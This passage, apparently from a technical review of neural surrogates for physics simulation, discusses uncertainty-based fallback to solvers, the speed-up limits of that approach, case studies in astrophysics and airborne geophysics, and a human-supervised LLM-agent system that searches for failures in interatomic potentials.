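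An optimiser that follows gradients can also leave the pool. In *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026), a gradient search over sensor positions moved into regions with few training examples, where the surrogate overestimated how well the sensors would work. A flow simulation showed that the resulting design was useless. Checking a random sample of ordinary sensor layouts would give little information about such a design.

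### Sending flagged inputs to the solver in use

The same division works once the surrogate is in use. The program computes the ensemble's disagreement on each new input, keeps the surrogate's answer if the disagreement is low, and runs the solver if it is high. This is called fallback. In the example, a user who sends the 5% of inputs with the highest disagreement to the solver avoids 600 of the 1,000 failures and receives the other 400 without warning.

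The saving depends mostly on how many inputs go to the solver. If the surrogate is s times faster than the solver, the ensemble has M members and a fraction d of the inputs is rerouted, then

speed-up = 1 / (M/s + d)

With a surrogate 100 times faster than the solver and five members, the ensemble takes 5% of the solver's time. Rerouting 20% of the inputs brings the total to 25%, which leaves a fourfold speed-up:

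| Share of inputs rerouted | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1 |

If 20% of inputs are flagged and sent to the solver, the speed-up is at most fivefold, even with a surrogate that takes no time. A faster network therefore helps less than a score that finds the same failures while flagging fewer inputs. Also solving a random 1% of the unflagged inputs reduces the speed-up only from 4 to 3.9, and lets the user keep estimating how many failures the score misses.

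Falling back to the solver also increases the number of queries needed before the surrogate saves as much compute as its training data took to generate. If that data took 10,000 solver runs, a single surrogate 100 times faster than the solver, with no fallback, reaches that point after about 10,100 queries. An ensemble of five such surrogates that sends 20% of queries to the solver saves an average of only three quarters of a solver run per query, so it needs about 13,300 queries.

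Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained surrogates for a chemical reaction that forms moving fronts, a gas flow with shocks, and a bouncing ball. They scored each case by the difference between one long prediction and two successive predictions of half the length. This score works like the composition check described earlier and needs only one network. Sending the 25% of cases with the highest scores to the solver cut the average error by 43% to 52%, and the program was still about three times as fast as running the solver on every case. Sending a random 25% would have cut the error by about 25%, so the score was useful but far from perfect.

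This score had a higher average AUROC than a three-member ensemble (0.82 against 0.77). It did worse than chance in one of 54 settings, which had unfamiliar gravity and ball bounciness. The errors in that setting came mainly from miscounting collisions, which the score does not measure.

A program's failure rate can be low overall but high among the answers the surrogate still gives. *Selective boundary condition reduction via learned error gating* (2026) points this out for a program that chooses between a full physical law and a simplified one. The program's calibration limits how often it makes an unsafe choice overall, but not how often the simplified law is wrong when chosen. If a program reroutes 90% of its inputs away from the surrogate and 0.4% of all its answers are surrogate failures, then 4% of the surrogate's answers are failures.

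### When rerouting saves no time

In a simulation that feeds the surrogate's output back in, the share of rerouted inputs can grow until the saving disappears. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a surrogate to replace the routine that computes how neutrinos exchange energy with matter in a simulation of a collapsing star. The program calls this routine for every grid cell at every time step. The surrogate took 17% of the routine's time per cell. Measuring how far each cell's state was from the training data, to decide which cells to reroute, took another 39%.

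Write r for the surrogate's time and g for the time of the check, both as fractions of the solver's time. The routine then runs faster only if the rerouted share is below

(1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

which is 53% here. The check rerouted a median of 96.8% of the cells, and the whole simulation ran at 0.96 times its original speed.

Small errors had pushed the simulated star into states that no real run visits. These states were typically 73 times as far from the nearest training states as neighbouring training states were from each other, so the check flagged them correctly. A better surrogate reduced rerouting only slightly. Of two networks, the one that ran four times as long before crashing still had 98.1% of its cells rerouted, compared with 99.7% for the other. Ensemble disagreement separated good states from bad ones better than distance did, but a check based on it still rerouted 94% of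 cells.

The check was good at finding large errors (AUROC 0.996) but poor at finding the small ones that accumulate (AUROC 0.66). One run with fallback never crashed, yet its density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps because the errors, each too small to flag, were all in the same direction. Random solver checks of single steps could reveal such a bias if the tester averages the signed errors instead of counting failures.

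Thümmler and Kuroda also found that the routine took up only 16.9% of the running time on the processor that limited the simulation's speed. Even a perfect surrogate that took no time would have made the simulation only 1.2 times faster.

### Fallback in an airborne survey

The electromagnetic surrogate of Chung and colleagues, which predicts the signal an aircraft records above a given piece of ground, shows how fallback works when the geology changes. They trained five networks on ground models typical of the Capricorn region in Western Australia. With the 95th-percentile threshold described earlier, they then tested the surrogate on models of four other regions, with 125 test cases for each:

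| Region | Median error | Share of cases sent to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Capricorn (training region) | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Denmark | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Zeeland | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| Seward Peninsula, Alaska | 67.7% | 32.8% |

Disagreement separated the difficult regions from the easy ones. Within the Seward region, however, the surrogate still handled about two thirds of the cases. The median error there was 67.7%, so roughly half of the predictions had errors at least that large. Even if every rerouted case was one of those, about a quarter of the remaining predictions would have errors that large. Chung and colleagues do not report the error that remains after rerouting.

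A user could also learn from the share of cases flagged across a whole region. The threshold should flag about 5% of ordinary cases, or six in 125, but it flagged 41 in Seward. This is strong evidence that the surrogate does not suit the region, and a reason to distrust the unflagged cases too.

Chung and colleagues trained the networks on the regions where predictions had been poor. They added one region at a time and replayed stored examples from earlier regions so that the networks would not forget them. The final error was 11.5% in Seward, 2.8% in Denmark and 4.0% in Capricorn.

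Retraining the surrogate was the only practical remedy at the scale of the full survey, which has over two million measurement points. For each point, the program compares the recorded signal with predictions for 10,000 possible ground models. The surrogate did this for the whole survey in 25 seconds, while the solver would take about 26,300 years. Running the solver on even 5% of the points would take about 1,300 years. The check flagged no points within the range of flying heights used in training.

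It is hard to say how reassuring this is. Among measurements at the same flying height, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.485 for an earlier, less accurate ensemble and −0.014 for the later one. As the networks improved, they also became more alike, so their disagreement was less informative about the remaining errors.

Random checks matter more in this situation. Chung and colleagues reran the analysis with the solver at fifteen points, using 400 ground models at each, and the two methods agreed on 85.5% of the best-fitting models. But all fifteen points were on the flight line they had used to design the Capricorn ground models. Running the solver on 300 random pairs of a survey point and a ground model would take about three hours. If none failed, the failure rate across the survey's predictions would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

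### MLIP Detective: an AI agent that proposes where to look

*MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, September 2026) uses AI agents to look for failures of a single interatomic potential. The agents are language models, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus models, that can write and run programs. Unlike disagreement or random sampling, they use knowledge of physics to guess where the potential might be wrong.

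The system starts from the potential's results on an existing benchmark, a committee of other potentials, and a list of physical rules written by people. For example, the force must equal the slope of the energy, and atoms must repel each other at very short distances. The search then has four steps:

1. A lead agent proposes several ways in which the potential might fail and picks the one that would matter most in practice.
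2. It writes down the failures it expects before any test runs, so that it cannot later treat whatever turns up as a success.
3. Other agents run the same simulations on the potential and on the committee. They look for disagreement and for broken physical rules, and at least one of them tests whether the fault matters in a realistic application.
4. The lead agent drops the idea or sends it to a person, with a report, the code and the input files for a DFT check.

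The agents cannot run DFT during the search, and they cannot declare a failure confirmed.

In one run, the agents examined MACE-MPA-0 on a benchmark of 36 cases in which an atom or molecule sticks to a metal surface. The five cases with large errors all paired nickel or cobalt with oxygen or a molecule containing it. The lead agent suspected a fault in the training data and predicted that the same error would appear with other metals and with fluorine. The agents then tested 112 combinations of metals and attached atoms or molecules. MACE-MPA-0 gave the attached state a higher energy than the separated parts in 27 of the 40 combinations that the hypothesis covered, and in none of the other 72.

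The likely cause is that the training data mix two kinds of DFT energy, because the database applies a correction only when certain metals occur together with oxygen or fluorine. One committee member, SevenNet-Omni, can predict energies that match either of two data sets. When the agents switched it to the mixed data, its predicted energies rose by 4.8 eV on average in the suspect combinations and changed by only 0.02 eV elsewhere.

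Other researchers had already reported this inconsistency. The logs contain no sign that the agents looked it up, but the language model may have read about it during training. The human reviewer decided that the earlier reports made new DFT calculations unnecessary.

An earlier prototype found a fault in MACE-MPA-0 on carbon monoxide on copper, the benchmark case that the model predicted best. Its prediction was within 0.04 eV of experiment, so ranking the benchmark's cases by error would have put this one last. The benchmark could not show the fault because it measures only the energy of the molecule at its resting place. The agent moved the molecule away from the surface and found an energy barrier that was absent in all three committee potentials. People then recalculated the path by a more careful method and ran DFT at 25 points along it. MACE-MPA-0 put the barrier at 0.208 eV, and DFT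 gave 0.022 eV.

People still wrote the system's physical rules and the agents' instructions, chose the benchmark and the committee, ran the DFT calculations and made the final judgement. Okuno and colleagues say that the agents rarely propose kinds of failure that the rules do not cover, and that experts' limited time for checking restricts how many findings the system can deliver. The study covers only a few runs and does not compare the agents with random search or with tests designed by experts.

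The agents are instructed to suspect the test itself if every potential shows the same anomaly. This avoids many false alarms from badly built simulations, but it could lead the agents to dismiss a real error that all the potentials share, unless the error breaks an exact physical rule. The members of a committee trained entirely on the mixed data might have agreed with each other on the 27 anomalies. Because the agents choose their tests deliberately, estimating how often a potential fails still requires a random sample.

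Some findings need a better reference than ordinary DFT. In another run, the agents reported that SevenNet-Omni overestimates the attraction between pairs of certain atoms, such as tungsten or antimony, at medium distances. A DFT check would take only 32 small calculations, but DFT is unreliable for pairs of transition-metal atoms such as tungsten. Testing the claim reliably would take methods that need more computation, and nobody has run them yet.
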